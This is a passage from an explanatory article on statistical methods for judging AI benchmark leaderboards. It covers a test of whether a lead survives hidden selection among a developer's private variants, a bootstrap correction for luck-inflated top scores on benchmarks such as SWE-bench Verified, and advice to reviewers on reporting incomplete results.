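They begin with the lead divided by its standard error, $z$. They then suppose that the developer's variants are all exactly as good as the rival model, which is the hardest case to rule out if none is truly better. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the best of $k$ variants leads by more than $x$ is

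$$P(\text{lead} > x) = \mathbb{E}_G\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-G}{\sqrt{1-\rho_w}}\right)^{k}\right] .$$

$G$ is the luck that all the variants share in the comparison with the rival, and $\rho_w$ is the correlation between the variants' scores. The term raised to the power $k$ is the chance that every variant stays below $x$. The last step is to increase $k$ until the probability passes 5%. Nobody outside the company knows $\rho_w$, so the result is a curve showing the largest acceptable $k$ for each assumed minimum correlation.

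The Bonferroni correction is a cruder version that can be used without knowing how the variants are correlated. A lead of $z = 2.61$ would arise by chance in about 0.45% of single comparisons. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 0.45% gives 11, so the lead remains significant with up to 11 hidden variants.

Yang and Chen applied their method to 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different developers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden variants, and the median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. Sampling error alone made nearly all these comparisons inconclusive, so hidden selection was irrelevant to them. The result doesn't show that larger leads are unreliable, because neighbours in such a long list are usually close.

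The first-placed model led by 2.61 standard errors. If every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, that lead could survive selection from up to 17 variants, or up to eight after allowing for the chance that selection also distorted the estimates used in the calculation. Surviving selection from 27, the number of private models traced to Meta on Chatbot Arena, would require a minimum correlation of 0.85, but the highest minimum that Yang and Chen measured on comparable scores was 0.79. By contrast, the fourth-placed model on the leaderboard's second version led by 3.01 standard errors, and that lead survived selection from 27 variants under every adjustment in their main analysis.

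The right correlation is hard to choose, and a different choice could reverse an analyst's conclusion about a lead. In one family of related models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores. GSM8K, the smaller benchmark, had only 1,319 questions and so produced 91% of the random variation in that average, and the models' answers were less alike on it. When Yang and Chen treated each MMLU subject as a block, the correlation of the averages rose to 0.92.

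To test the method, Yang and Chen took 12 families of public models, pretended that only the best model in each was visible, and repeated the selection 100,000 times. The formula was conservative in all 12 families. They also trained six families themselves and found no clear failure in 17 of 18 tests. The exception disappeared when they allowed the models' scores to vary by different amounts.

The method assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark results. If the developer used each score to design the next variant, the guarantee no longer holds. Even when the assumption holds, a real lead can fail the test. A lead that passes shows that at least one of the developer's variants truly beats the rival, but that variant may not be the one released.

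### Correcting the winner's score

Luck can inflate the top score on a leaderboard even if every developer enters only one model and publishes the result. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates this inflation with a bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing data.

For a benchmark with $N$ tasks, the procedure draws a smaller number $n$ at random, allowing repeats, and ranks all the models on them. It then subtracts the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. After thousands of draws, the estimated inflation is

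$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}} \times \text{average of (winner's score on the draw − its score on all } N \text{ tasks)} .$$

The square root adjusts for the extra noise in a smaller set of tasks. Leading models are often nearly tied, and a standard bootstrap would make the small gaps between them look real. Drawing fewer than $N$ tasks adds enough noise to outweigh those gaps. The same draws also show how often each model comes first, second and so on.

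On the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of February 2026, two systems tied for first at 79.2%. Subtracting the estimated inflation of 0.9 points lowers both scores to 78.3%. Each system came first in about 30% of the draws, and the analysis did not establish which of 13 leading systems, out of 173, was best. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test of only 50 tasks.

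The first validation ranked models on a random half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the top model's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The second validation used simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which the models' true abilities were known. The correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21, but it reduced the typical error on a single leaderboard only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction therefore removes most of the average bias, but it may be too large or too small for a particular winner.

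The bootstrap treats the tasks as independent draws from a larger population, although many SWE-bench tasks come from the same software project. Allowing results on tasks from the same project to be correlated barely changed the estimate (1.16 points instead of 1.12 in that comparison). The supporting theory also assumes that models within a group are exactly tied. More importantly for a reviewer, the correction covers only the entries on the leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* lists selective reporting as a separate source of bias. If a developer entered the best of ten private variants, the bootstrap would treat it as one ordinary entry.

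### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Could the missing tasks reverse a comparison? | Worst-case bounds and the break-even point | A scale with fixed ends for the bounds |
| How do systems with different gaps rank? | Partial rankings and Borda counts | Gaps unrelated to the results |
| How much could unpublished papers have raised an average? | A selection model or the Copas–Jackson bound | Standard errors, and an assumption about how publication works or how many papers are missing |
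| Could hidden variants explain a lead? | Yang and Chen's curve | Results for each question and an assumed correlation |
| How much did luck raise a leaderboard's top score? | The bootstrap in *SOTA or Luck?* | Results for each task and every entry |

Reviewers often lack the information these methods need, because many papers publish only one score per task and nobody outside the team knows how many variants it tried. In that case, reviewers should describe the results on the reported components and name those components with every average. They should also give the number of gaps under each code and show how the conclusion changes under several assumptions, including at least one unfavourable to the new systems. If the order of two systems depends on the assumption, reviewers should leave them unranked.

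A fair summary of system A would be that it beat the baseline by an average of 3.3 points on tasks 1 to 3 and has no reported scores for tasks 4 to 6. A would fall behind overall if it trailed the baseline by an average of more than 3.3 points on tasks 4 to 6. If similar systems often trail by that much on those tasks, the summary should also mention this and shouldn't call A the better system.
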